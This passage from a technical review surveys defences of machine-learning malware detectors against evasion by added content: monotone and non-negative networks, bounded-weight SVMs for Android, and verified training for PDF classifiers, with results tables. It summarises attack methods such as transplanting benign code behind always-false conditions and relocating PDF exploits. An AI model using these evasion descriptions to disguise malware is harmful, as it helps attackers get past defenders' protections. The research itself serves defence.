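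The argument also depends on the network processing each window separately. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reviews a shift in raw-byte detection from convolutional networks like MalConv to transformers. A transformer's representation of one part of a file depends on the other parts, so appended bytes can change the values it computes for the original content. Non-negative weights after the pooling step would not be enough to make such a model monotone.

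### The objection from Mal2GCN

*MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) argues that MalConv can never be monotone, even with non-negative weights, because of its embedding layer. This is true if monotone means that raising a byte's value never lowers the score, because the embedding's lookup table can assign smaller numbers to byte 66 than to byte 65. But an attacker who appends bytes doesn't change the existing ones, so the guarantee against appending doesn't need this kind of monotonicity. The embedding does matter for replaced bytes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and for padding, where the problem is simple to fix.

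Kargarnovin and colleagues also cite Ceschin and colleagues (2019), Ebrahimi and colleagues (2021) and Lucas and colleagues (2021) as evidence that appending attacks evade the non-negative MalConv. The title of the third paper, *Malware Makeover: Breaking ML-Based Static Analysis by Modifying Executable Bytes*, suggests changes to existing bytes and not just additions. An attack that succeeded only by adding bytes after the end of a file would have to exploit the padding, because the argument above leaves no other way to lower the score.

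The Mal2GCN paper's own experiment tests a different attack. The researchers took the source code of Lime Crypter, a program criminals can use to hide malware from antivirus products, and added code full of strings and function calls typical of benign software. They put this code behind conditions that are never true, so it never runs. They compiled 2,000 variants and measured how many each detector caught. Their detector, Mal2GCN, does not read raw bytes. It uses a graph of which functions in a program call which others, and describes each function by counting how often it uses any of 500 system calls and 500 strings.

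| Training | Variants caught by MalConv | Variants caught by Mal2GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.15% | 40.05% |
| With examples of similar attacks | 35.65% | 75.20% |
| With non-negative weights | 0.08% | 100% |

The non-negative MalConv did worst, with an evasion rate of 99.92%. Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect that recompiling the program removed many of the malicious byte patterns MalConv had learned. If so, the attack only added content to the source code but replaced content in the compiled file. An attacker who has the source code can do this easily, so the result shows a serious limitation of raw-byte detectors, but it doesn't show that appending works or that the embedding is to blame.

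The 100% for the non-negative Mal2GCN is also less conclusive than it looks, since all 2,000 variants come from one program. On ordinary files, the constraint lowered accuracy less for Mal2GCN (from 97.44% to 96.41%) than for MalConv (from 94.98% to 90.50%). Mal2GCN's proof covers code inserted inside existing functions, which can only raise the counts. But Mal2GCN averages over all the functions in a program, so an attacker may be able to lower the score by adding many nearly empty functions. These would count even if they were unconnected to the rest of the program, because Mal2GCN links isolated functions to the main one before it computes the average. Raff and colleagues chose max pooling because of this washing-out problem.

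### Why constraining the last layer is not enough

Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer of MalConv, but they also state that their method works for any network in which the last layer has non-negative weights and non-negative inputs. That is wrong in general. Suppose a hidden unit computes

h = ReLU(2a − 2c)

where a is one if a file writes into another program's memory and c is one if it contains a copyright notice. The network flags a file when h is at least 1. The last layer has a weight of +1, and its input h is never negative, so it meets the condition. Malware that writes into another program's memory gives h = 2, and the network flags it. Adding a copyright notice brings h down to 0, and the malware passes.

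Herzog and colleagues tested this case on Android apps, using DeepDrebin, a network that takes 10,000 yes-or-no features and has two hidden layers of 200 units. They constrained only the last layer in one version, DeepDrebin\*, and all the layers in another, DeepDrebin+. A white-box attacker could transplant up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious one.

| Version | Constrained layers | F1 on unmodified apps | Evasion rate |
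|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | None | 0.375 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin\* | Last only | 0.175 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin+ | All | 0.131 | 0% |

Constraining only the last layer therefore cut the F1 score by more than half and gave no protection against this attacker. A much weaker attacker, who picked pieces of benign code at random and knew nothing about the detector's features, evaded DeepDrebin\* about as often as the unconstrained version (51% and 50% of the time).

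Mal2GCN shows a similar pattern. With no constraint, it caught 40.05% of the 2,000 variants. When Kargarnovin and colleagues constrained only the final classifier, it caught 8.55%. It caught 98.85% when they constrained only the earlier graph layers, and 100% when they constrained both.

In MalConv, negative weights in the earlier layers would do less damage. Bytes added to the window where the original file ends could lower that window's output. But if the added bytes begin in a new window and padding has no effect, max pooling preserves what the existing windows contributed, and nothing in a new window can cancel it. In DeepDrebin, the first layer adds up the contributions of all the features, so they can cancel. (Herzog and colleagues use max pooling for the same reason in their own Android detector, MalSets.)

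### What a non-negative network can express

With yes-or-no features, a non-negative ReLU network can represent any monotone rule. Any such rule amounts to a list of feature combinations, each of which is enough to flag a file. For a combination of k features, one hidden unit can compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

Each unit equals one if the file has all k of its features and zero otherwise. The network adds up these units and flags the file if the total is at least one. All the weights are positive, and only the biases are negative. Some rules need an enormous number of units, and training may not find the right weights, but the non-negative constraint itself doesn't exclude any monotone rule.

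Features that can take many values, such as counts, are harder for a non-negative ReLU network to handle. The network computes a *convex* function, so the score at the midpoint between two files is never higher than the average of their scores. If both files score below the threshold, so does every point between them, which makes the region the network classes as benign convex too.

This excludes some sensible monotone rules. Suppose a detector should flag programs that delete at least three files and open at least three network connections. A program with ten deletions and no connections is benign, and so is one with ten connections and no deletions. A program midway between them has five of each and should be flagged, but a non-negative ReLU network that labels the first two benign must also label this one benign. Replacing each count with yes-or-no features such as "at least three deletions"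 solves the problem, and Incer and colleagues recoded their counts similarly for their trees. Units that are monotone but not convex, such as sigmoids or units that take the smallest of several inputs, also solve it.

### Relaxing the constraint

In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried discouraging negative weights instead of forbidding them. He used 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, with 545,333 yes-or-no features. His network had the same layout as DeepDrebin, with two hidden layers of 200 units. The attacker could only add features found in an app's manifest, and at each step added the one that most favoured a benign verdict.

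| Network | Evasion rate | Missed malware | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 96.7% | 6.29% | 0.21% |
| No negative weights | 0% | 6.29% | 0.75% |
| Penalty on negative weights | 18.86% | 11.15% | 1.71% |

The penalty, which grew in proportion to the size of each negative weight, did worse than the strict constraint on all three measures. Kouzemtchenko suggests one reason is that a small negative weight incurs only a small penalty, even though a later layer can multiply its effect by a large positive weight. He also tried penalising the values inside the network instead of the weights, without significant improvement.

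He also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of the first. It appeared to reduce evasion to 3.4%. But 95.3% of the modified malware that had fooled the undefended network also evaded the distilled one. Distillation had made successful changes harder to compute but had not eliminated them, as the strict constraint does.

The strict constraint reduced performance much less in Kouzemtchenko's network than in the similar network of Herzog and colleagues, which lost 65% of its F1. His network had 545,333 features, compared with 10,000 in theirs. Herzog and colleagues also trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. Kouzemtchenko does not describe a test on later apps. It's unclear which difference matters more, but the test on later apps is closer to how an antivirus product works.

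### Monotone networks for execution logs

The monotone models that score a program as it runs are also neural networks. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Kaspersky, made every step from the log of events to the score monotone. Their system first builds a graph that connects each type of event to its arguments, such as file names, and extracts patterns from it. New log lines can extend these patterns or add others but never remove any. A network then converts the patterns to numbers, using the absolute value of each weight instead of setting negative weights to zero. Max pooling combines the results, and a monotone classifier produces the score.

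They compared three such classifiers: a linear one, a network with four hidden layers, and a *min-max network*, which computes ten groups of weighted sums, takes the smallest sum in each group, and then takes the largest of those ten. Taking the smallest sum lets the min-max network express rules like the one about deletions and connections, which a non-negative ReLU network can't.

The training set had 2.9 million logs and the test set had 1.2 million. On complete logs, an unconstrained network had an AUC of 0.999998, compared with 0.987 for the linear classifier, 0.992 for the deep one and 0.994 for the min-max network. At these AUCs, out of a million pairs of one malicious and one benign log, the unconstrained network ranks about two wrongly and the min-max network about 6,200.

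The comparison reverses when the detector classifies a program as it runs. Chistyakov and colleagues rescored the log after every new line and used the highest score, since a real detector would stop the program as soon as the score crossed the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 logs, the unconstrained network's AUC fell to 0.511, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to its reliance on signs of harmless behaviour, which may not appear until later in the log. The monotone models' AUCs did not change, because their highest score is always the score for the complete log.

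Even so, a monotone detector may need to monitor a program for some time before flagging it. In one log, ransomware modified files one after another and changed their extensions. The deep monotone network's score rose throughout but crossed the threshold only after about 350 events. Stopping the program at that point would have saved the remaining files but not those it had already encrypted.

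## Linear Android classifiers with bounded weights

A non-negative linear model ignores every sign that a file is harmless. A milder defence keeps those signs but limits the weight of each, so the attacker has to add many features instead of a few. Researchers have tested this mainly on Android apps, with a detector called Drebin.

### The features and the classifier

Arp and colleagues published Drebin in 2014 and made it light enough to run on a phone. An Android app is a zip archive, and Drebin reads two of the files inside it without running the app. One is the manifest, which declares the app's parts and the permissions it wants. The other holds the compiled code. Drebin extracts eight kinds of strings from them:

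| File | Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware the app uses | Touchscreen |
| Manifest | Permissions it requests | Sending SMS messages |
| Manifest | Components, such as screens and background services | A receiver for push messages |
| Manifest | Intents, the events and requests it responds to | The user opening the app |
| Code | API calls that need a permission | Posting a notification |
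| Code | Permissions the code actually uses | Reading browser history |
| Code | API calls that reach sensitive data | Looking up the phone's network operator |
| Code | Network addresses | www.searchmobileonline.com |

A collection of about 127,000 apps yields more than a million different strings. Each app becomes a row of ones and zeros, x, and Drebin flags it as malware when

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b ≥ 0

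Drebin learns the weights w and the bias b with a linear *support vector machine*, or SVM. Let y be +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one. The SVM chooses the weights and bias that minimise

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first part penalises large weights. The second part penalises every malicious app that scores below +1 and every benign app that scores above −1. The constant C sets the balance between the two.

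Drebin can explain a verdict by listing the app's features with the largest weights. An attacker who knows the weights can likewise use them to find the features most worth adding.

### How bounds on the weights slow an attacker down

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) found that changing one feature could lower an ordinary SVM's score by up to about 2.5. Training only requires malware to score at least +1, so one or two such changes can cancel all the malicious evidence in an app. When they attacked this SVM, the feature they changed most often was a call that retrieves the text of an SMS message. Only 2.4% of the malware contained this call, and its presence lowered an app's score.

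Their alternative, Sec-SVM, minimises the same expression as the ordinary SVM but limits every weight:

w_k^lb ≤ w_k ≤ w_k^ub for every feature k

The lower and upper bounds are lb and ub. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and after each step it moves any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound. A lower bound of zero would produce a non-negative model. Demontis and colleagues tried lower bounds of −1, −0.5 and −0.1.

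Suppose a malicious app scores 1.95. If weights can go down to −1, an attacker may need only two additions to bring the score below zero and evade detection. With a floor of −0.1, nineteen additions can subtract at most 1.9, so evasion takes at least twenty. If no weight is below −L, then k additions lower the score by at most kL, and the app stays flagged as long as kL is no larger than its original score, f(x). The certified radius is therefore f(x)/L, rounded down, which is one addition with a floor of −1 and nineteen with a floor of −0.1.

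The bound makes evasion harder, but it doesn't make the score monotone. An attacker can still get the app past the detector by adding twenty features with the lowest allowed weight, and a detector with thousands of features may have far more than twenty of these.

Bounding the weights makes evasion harder only if the weights become small relative to the scores. Dividing every weight and the bias by ten would satisfy a tighter bound without changing any verdict or making any attack harder. Sec-SVM avoids this because its training still penalises malware that scores below +1. When no single feature can contribute much, the model has to combine evidence from many features to reach that score.

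### Why the largest weight matters

Let x′ be the app after an attacker has changed K of its features. Because each feature is either zero or one, the drop in score satisfies

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ |w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K · max|w|

where the middle expression adds up the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. If the attacker's cost is the number of features changed, the largest weight therefore limits the damage from each unit of cost.

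An attacker disguising an image may prefer to alter every pixel slightly, which calls for a different limit on the weights. The natural measure of the change is then the straight-line distance between the old and new images. For a given distance, the largest possible drop in score depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights, which an ordinary SVM already keeps small.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, trace this link to a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. Under mild conditions, training a linear SVM to withstand worst-case noise of a limited total size gives the same result as training it on clean data with a penalty on its weights. The right penalty depends on how the noise is measured. If it is measured as the total change across all features, which suits an attacker who alters only a few,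 the penalty falls on the largest weight. Consistent with this, Demontis and colleagues found in tests on images of handwritten digits that penalising the largest weight worked better against attacks that changed a few pixels a lot, while the ordinary SVM worked better against slight blurring.

### Testing Sec-SVM against five kinds of attacker

Demontis and colleagues ran the main test of Sec-SVM on the original Drebin collection of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. They counted an app as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flagged it, and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, gave the simulated attackers another 30,000 to learn from, and tested on the rest. They kept only the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps, which barely affected accuracy.

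They compared Sec-SVM with the ordinary SVM and with an older method that spreads out the weights by training 50 SVMs, each on a random 80% of the training apps and half of the features, and averaging their weights. An SVM trained without a heavily weighted feature has to rely on others, so the averaged classifier depends less on any single feature. It is still a single linear classifier and takes no longer to run than one SVM.

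The simplest attacker submits malware unchanged. The second attacker knows nothing about the detector and runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool developers use to protect their code from copying. A *mimicry* attacker knows which features the detector reads and makes malware resemble a separate sample of benign apps. A limited-knowledge attacker also knows the learning algorithm and trains a substitute classifier on the 30,000 apps set aside. The strongest attacker knows the detector's actual weights. Demontis and colleagues ran the last three attacks in two versions, one that only added features and one that could also remove features found in the code.

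On unmodified malware, the averaged classifier did best, with a detection rate above 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were only slightly worse. A version of Sec-SVM restricted to manifest features, which attackers can't easily remove, did much worse. DexGuard, a tool that renames and encrypts code but leaves most of the manifest intact, made little difference to any of them. On about 1,500 malicious apps, each disguised with DexGuard in seven ways, detection never fell below 90% at the same false positive rate.

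When the attacker knew the weights, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, and Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. Changing one feature lowered the score by at most 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, about 1 for the averaged classifier and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

Sec-SVM's weight bounds were chosen by cross-validation, in which detection of unmodified malware counted 100 times as much as detection under attack. The limit on positive weights was higher than the limit on negative ones. Given the values tried and the largest weight of 0.5, the floor on negative weights was probably −0.1. An attacker who could both add and remove features therefore gained more by removing them, for example by hiding the call that looks up the phone's network operator.

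Fleshman and colleagues cite these results as showing that additions lower Sec-SVM's detection rate from 95% to 60%. The 95% figure is plausible, because Sec-SVM did slightly worse than a classifier that detected more than 96% of malware. The 60% figure is misleading without the number of changes, because it is the rate after fifteen changes, and an attacker who makes more can only lower it further.

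Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that Sec-SVM's performance against well-informed attackers may be unsatisfactory, and suggest retraining it often and varying the training data so that attackers can't learn the weights. Mimicry was less effective for a given number of changes, but with enough changes it produced malware whose features were nearly the same as those of benign apps. Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to Drebin's features rather than its learning algorithm, because no classifier can separate two groups that look alike to it. The problem is less severe if the attacker can only add features, because the original features remain and a monotone classifier can still use them.

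### Transplanting code from harmless apps

Sec-SVM protects users only if making fifteen changes is much harder for an attacker than making two. Demontis and colleagues thought it would be. An attacker can request unused permissions or insert code that never runs, but a scanner that examines only reachable code would ignore the inserted code. The attacker would then have to add calls to code that does run, and a single mistake can make Android shut down the app. Demontis and colleagues concluded that adding many features may not always be feasible.

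Pierazzi and colleagues tested that assumption by building real apps. They first collected useful code from benign apps:

1. They took the 500 features with the most strongly negative weights and looked for benign apps that contained each one.
2. For each feature, they extracted up to five pieces of working code. Each piece included the feature itself, all the functions it called and the statements that prepared its inputs.
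3. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to see which other features came with it, and discarded any piece that would raise the score overall.

To disguise a malicious app, their program ranked the pieces by how much each would lower the app's score, selected them in that order until the app would pass, and inserted them all at once. Each piece could add at most one permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

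The inserted code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malware works as before. A scanner could remove such code if it recognised that the condition was false. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore built each condition from a randomly generated logic puzzle with about 40 variables and 184 clauses, which is very hard to solve by examining the code. They also installed and started every modified app on an emulator to check that the changes hadn't broken it.

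They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones, and trained an ordinary SVM and a version of Sec-SVM that kept every weight between -0.25 and 0.25. The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. They attacked the ones each detector flagged, first aiming for scores just past the threshold and then for scores well within the range typical of benign apps.

| Detector | Target score | Malware flagged before the attack | Modified apps built without software errors | Evasion rate among those |
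|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Just past the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| SVM | Well past it | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just past the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Well past it | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The evasion rate of 100% leaves out apps that the software failed to modify. If those count as failures, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of the malware that Sec-SVM had flagged, or 73.3% with the more ambitious target. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in FlowDroid, the program analysis tool they used, and not to any obstacle in principle. The failure rate was higher for Sec-SVM, perhaps because evading it required inserting more code.

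Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 added features on average, more than the ordinary SVM required. These additions moved the apps' overall statistics towards the high end of the range for benign apps, but the vast majority stayed within limits that cover 99.7% of benign apps. The statistics differed little between apps built to evade Sec-SVM and those built to evade the ordinary SVM. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

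The bounds therefore raised the number of features the attacker had to change much more than the effort required, because one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once and a program can do the transplanting. Counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues did, overstates the protection. Retraining would help somewhat, since the collected code stays useful only as long as the weights don't change much, but the attacker can automate the collection too. Pierazzi and colleagues mention monotone classifiers as a promising alternative, although they note that these reduce detection and that choosing suitable features takes work.

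Their figures also suggest that Sec-SVM can lose more accuracy than Demontis and colleagues found. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM flagged 90% of the malicious test apps and Sec-SVM only 69%, even though Pierazzi and colleagues had chosen the bound to lower the AUC by no more than 2%. The two detectors may have had different false positive rates, so the comparison is not exact, and Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to minor problems in their training procedure.

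### Does even evidence mean a robust classifier?

Simulating attacks on every candidate classifier takes a lot of computing time. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether a developer could instead measure how evenly a classifier spreads its evidence. One of their measures is

E = (|r₁| + … + |r_m|) / (m · max|r|)

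where each r is the contribution of one feature to the score and m is the number of features considered. E is the average contribution as a share of the largest. It equals 1 if all contributions are the same size and 1/m if only one feature counts. For a linear model, the most useful version counts only the features present in the app, with their weights as the contributions.

Sec-SVM and four other classifiers were trained on the Drebin collection and on about 130,000 newer apps from 2014 to 2016, then attacked only by adding content to malware. Sec-SVM detected slightly less unmodified malware than the others, but evading it took more than 20 additions on average.

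For a given classifier, malware with more evenly spread evidence also tended to be harder to disguise. Using a second measure of evenness, the rank correlation for the four linear classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 on the Drebin apps, but only from 0.26 to 0.42 on the newer ones. (A value of 1 would mean that evenness and robustness put the apps in exactly the same order.)

These correlations are too weak to replace a simulated attack, as two of the apps that Melis and colleagues examine in detail show. Sec-SVM's evidence was more even for a program that sends premium-rate text messages (E = 66%) than for a sample of another malware family, Plankton (53%). Yet the text-message program took at least 31 additions to disguise, while the Plankton sample took 39.

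There is also reason to doubt that evenness itself protects a linear model against additions. An attacker can lower any app's score by nearly the same amount by adding features with negative weights that the app lacks. Apps differ mostly in their scores before the attack. An app with many malicious features may have both a high score and evenly spread evidence, which would produce the correlation without evenness being the cause.

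### Sparse models

A model is *sparse* if most of its weights are zero. Sparse models need less memory and are easier to interpret, which is useful on a phone. Demontis and colleagues argue that sparsity conflicts with security because an attacker can defeat a model that relies on few features by changing only those. In their view, a secure model spreads its weight over many features, including redundant ones.

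The sign of the weights matters more against additions than their number. Suppose two invented models have ten features each. The first has five weights of +0.5 and five of −0.5, so its weights are perfectly even, but an attacker can lower its score by 2.5 by adding the five features with negative weights. The second has one weight of +2 and nine zeros, which is the lowest possible evenness for ten features, but no addition can lower its score because it has no negative weights.

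The n-gram models of Fleshman and colleagues are a real example. Added content always fooled the ordinary model, even though it was sparse, but never fooled the non-negative one. Removing the remaining evidence that a file is benign made the model robust without spreading its weights more evenly.

The earlier PDF experiment in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* points the same way. Its detector counted 114 keywords in each file, and the attacker could only raise the counts. Demontis and colleagues compared several penalties on the weights, including a new one that combines two others:

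(1 − ρ)(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) + ρ · max|w|

The first term pushes many weights to exactly zero, the second limits the largest weight, and ρ sets the balance between them. Penalising only the largest weight gave the best protection. The combined penalty gave reasonable protection with far fewer non-zero weights, and it beat the ordinary SVM although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that their evenness measure covers every possible change, while this attacker could only add content.

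The trade-off is real when attackers can also remove features. An attacker can defeat the second invented model by hiding the one feature that counts, and Sec-SVM's upper bound guards against this. A designer concerned only with additions doesn't need to cap positive weights. Sec-SVM also allows separate bounds for each feature, so a designer could set the lower bound to zero for features that are easy to add and keep negative weights only for those that attackers can't fake.

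## PDF classifiers trained to a proved property

Monotone trees and non-negative networks resist additions of any size, but the constraint lowers detection even when nobody is attacking. A designer can instead choose a smaller set of perturbations, train an ordinary network to withstand them, and prove file by file that no change in the set alters the verdict. The set is hard to choose. Attackers can easily make a change that falls just outside a set that is too small, but a set that is too large includes files that closely resemble benign ones, and a detector that flags those will flag real benign files too.

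*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier, simpler approach, retraining on evasive examples, had raised the false positive rate to as much as 85% for a PDF detector and 67% for an Android one. The paper's own method builds the perturbation set from the structure of a PDF.

### Why distances from image research fit files badly

In image research, the perturbation set usually contains every image within a small distance ε of the original, for example every image in which no pixel differs by more than ε. These images look the same to people, so the label should stay the same. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* contrasts this with malware, where the relevant set contains every program that behaves like the original, however different its contents.

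Limiting the number of features an attacker can change doesn't solve the problem. In the PDF data, altering a file's metadata changes at most 4 features, while altering its pages can change 1,195, though an attacker may find both equally easy. A limit of 4 would leave out most page insertions, and a limit of 1,195 would let the attacker change a third of all the features, including combinations that no valid PDF could have.

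### A distance for PDFs

A PDF consists of numbered objects that refer to one another. A PDF reader starts at the root object and follows the references to the pages, metadata and other objects. In a malicious PDF, one path often leads to an exploit, such as JavaScript that runs when the file opens. Keeping only the shortest path to each object turns the file into a tree.

Chen and colleagues took their features from Hidost, an earlier detector that records which paths a file contains. One such path is /Root/OpenAction/JS. Their data had 3,514 paths, in 42 subtrees directly below the root. They define the *subtree distance* between two PDFs as the number of these top-level subtrees that differ:

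d(x, x′) = number of subtrees j for which xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ

Adding one page or ten thousand pages under /Root/Pages therefore gives a distance of one. They rejected the features of another detector, PDFrate, because many of them are counts. Inserting pages can raise a page count almost without limit, so there is no useful bound on the classifier's inputs.

They then defined five properties, each requiring that a malicious PDF stay flagged after any change of a given kind:

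| Property | Allowed changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deletions within one top-level subtree | Remove all the metadata, or only its length field |
| B | Insertions within one subtree | Add hundreds of pages from a benign report |
| C | Deletions within two subtrees | Remove the metadata and the viewer preferences |
| D | Insertions within 41 of the 42 subtrees | Add benign content everywhere except under /Root/OpenAction |
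| E | Insertions anywhere | Add benign content under /Root/OpenAction as well |

Property E covers every additive attack that the features can capture. It is still weaker than monotonicity, which constrains the scores of all files, including benign ones. Chen and colleagues train their classifier to satisfy property E only for malicious files, and they check the property for each one.

The deletion properties cover some files that are no longer malware, because deleting a subtree may delete the exploit. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as the detector does not start flagging benign PDFs.

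### Bounding the worst case

Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Verified training adds a term for the worst file in the perturbation set D(x):

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)), over all x̃ in D(x)

Here y is the correct label. No one can calculate the maximum by trying every file, since the pages subtree alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features. *Adversarial training* runs an attack and uses the worst file it finds, but a better attack might find a worse one. Verified training uses an upper bound on the loss over every file in the set.

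The bound comes from passing ranges of values through the network. Take an invented network with two inputs: a is one if a PDF runs JavaScript on opening, and m is one if it has metadata. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(2a − m),  h₂ = ReLU(a + m),  f = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5

and flags the file if f is at least zero. A malicious PDF has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 0.5. The attacker may insert metadata, so m can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Both h₁ and h₂ then lie between 1 and 2, and f lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower end is negative, the proof fails.

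But no attack exists. The calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires m = 1, with the lowest h₂, which requires m = 0. Chen and colleagues used *symbolic interval analysis*, which avoids this error by writing each value as a formula in the inputs. Here h₁ is 2 − m and h₂ is 1 + m, which add up to 3 for any m. The score is therefore always 0.5, and the file has a certificate. When a ReLU could be on or off within the range, the method encloses it between two straight lines, which loosens the bound.

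*Verified robust accuracy* (VRA) is the share of test files that the method proves the classifier will label correctly after any change in the set. *Estimated robust accuracy* (ERA) is the share that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because a proof can fail even when no change in the set would cause an error, and an attack can miss changes that would.

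### What the trained models could prove

Chen and colleagues used the Contagio collection, with about 13,000 PDFs for training and 6,000 for testing. Their network had two hidden layers of 200 units. They calculated VRA on the 3,416 malicious test files that their software could parse, out of 3,448. The paper also gives the number of parsed files as 3,461, which is more than the total number of malicious test files. "Robust" in the table means verified training on the named properties, and all figures are percentages.

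| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Insertion VRA: B | D | E | Deletion VRA: A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.25 | 49.82 |
| Adversarial training, A+B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.51 | 87.47 |
| Ensemble A+B | 99.87 | 0.26 | 99.97 | 0 | 0 | 97.22 | 7.43 |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 99.04 | 1.78 | 99.04 | 99.04 | 99.04 | 7.67 | 0 |
| Robust A | 99.84 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.77 | 89.43 |
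| Robust B | 99.72 | 0.59 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 | 46.43 | 1.26 |
| Robust C | 99.54 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.94 | 99.77 |
| Robust D | 98.96 | 2.30 | 92.21 | 99.91 | 99.91 | 18.00 | 9.84 |
| Robust E | 99.14 | 1.93 | 91.86 | 99.21 | 99.21 | 62.68 | 6.12 |
| Robust A+B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 91.86 | 0 | 0 | 99.68 | 85.28 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.00 | 88.96 | 88.99 | 99.03 | 58.58 |

The ensemble flags a PDF if the base network flags any copy with one subtree removed. This is an early method related to certification by voting. A second ensemble, built for property D, had a VRA of zero throughout. Four other adversarially trained models had zero VRA on every insertion property, and monotone models with 10, 1,000 or 2,000 trees performed much like the 100-tree model.

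Larger perturbation sets raised false positives. Of the 2,698 benign test files, the ordinary network wrongly flagged about 2, Robust A+B about 15 and Robust A+B+E about 51. Property E alone raised false positives about as much as the monotone constraint did, which suggests that the increase comes from resisting unlimited insertions and not from how that resistance is enforced.

Some of the VRA figures understate the protection. Property B covers insertions within one subtree and property E covers insertions anywhere, so a file proved safe under E must also be safe under B. Robust E's VRA on property B should therefore be at least 99.21%, not the reported 91.86%. The interval method probably gave looser bounds on the smaller set of insertions.

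ERA can also overstate robustness. Under a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the feature that most favours a benign verdict, the adversarially trained A+B model had an ERA of 84.6% for property B and 94.7% for property E. True robust accuracy for E cannot exceed 84.6%, because an attacker who can insert anywhere can also use any insertion that succeeds within one subtree. The E figure came out higher because the attack searched the larger set of insertions poorly.

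### Attackers who ignore the properties

Real attackers can combine insertions and deletions. When Chen and colleagues ran a white-box gradient attack that did so, it fooled the ordinary network on every file, using at most 19 feature changes per file. Robust A+B still flagged 7.38% of the feature vectors after 200,000 steps. An exact solver evaded the monotone trees on every file, using at most 15 changes per file.

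Most of these evasions did not produce working malware. Chen and colleagues converted 495 of the modified vectors for each model back into PDFs and ran them in a sandbox. On average, 94% of the attempts against the neural networks failed to produce a working malicious PDF that escaped detection. All the attempts against the monotone models failed, because the solver had deleted the exploit.

They therefore also attacked with real files. Their evolutionary attack extends EvadeML, a program by Xu and colleagues that randomly inserts, deletes and replaces PDF objects. It keeps the variants that look most benign to the detector, and a sandbox checks that they are still malicious. They ran it on 495 malicious PDFs. In a separate *reverse mimicry* test, they inserted malicious content into benign PDFs and obtained 250 working files.

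| Model | Edits needed to evade on every file | Feature changes needed | Reverse mimicry files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | up to 2 | up to 133 | 0% |
| Adversarial training, A+B | up to 6 | up to 252 | 0% |
| Ensemble A+B | up to 7 | up to 300 | 0% |
| Robust A+B | up to 43 | up to 475 | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | attack ineffective | – | 48.8% |
| Robust A+B+E | attack ineffective | – | 50.8% |

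Robust A+B was much harder to evade than the ordinary network, but the attack still succeeded on every file. Defeating each of the first four models took between three days and two weeks on a desktop computer running 32 virtual machines. That is at most about 40 minutes per file, which is unlikely to deter a determined attacker.

### Insertion against deletion

The evolutionary attack failed against the monotone model because its edits to lower the score sometimes deleted the exploit. Chen and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack that moves the exploit, for example from /Root/OpenAction/JS to /Root/Pages/Kids/AA. This removes the original path but keeps the malware working. A single move cut the monotone model's ERA to 29.7%, and it reached zero within ten feature changes.

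Moving the exploit did not work against Robust A+B, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its two properties. But such a move combines a deletion in one subtree with an insertion in another, and each property covers only one kind of change, so the resistance is an experimental result that the certificates don't guarantee. A different adaptive attack, which spreads its changes over many subtrees, reduced the median number of edits needed to evade Robust A+B from 11 to 8. Against Robust A+B+E, an attack that both moved the exploit and spread its changes had stalled after three weeks, with 44% of the malware still detected.

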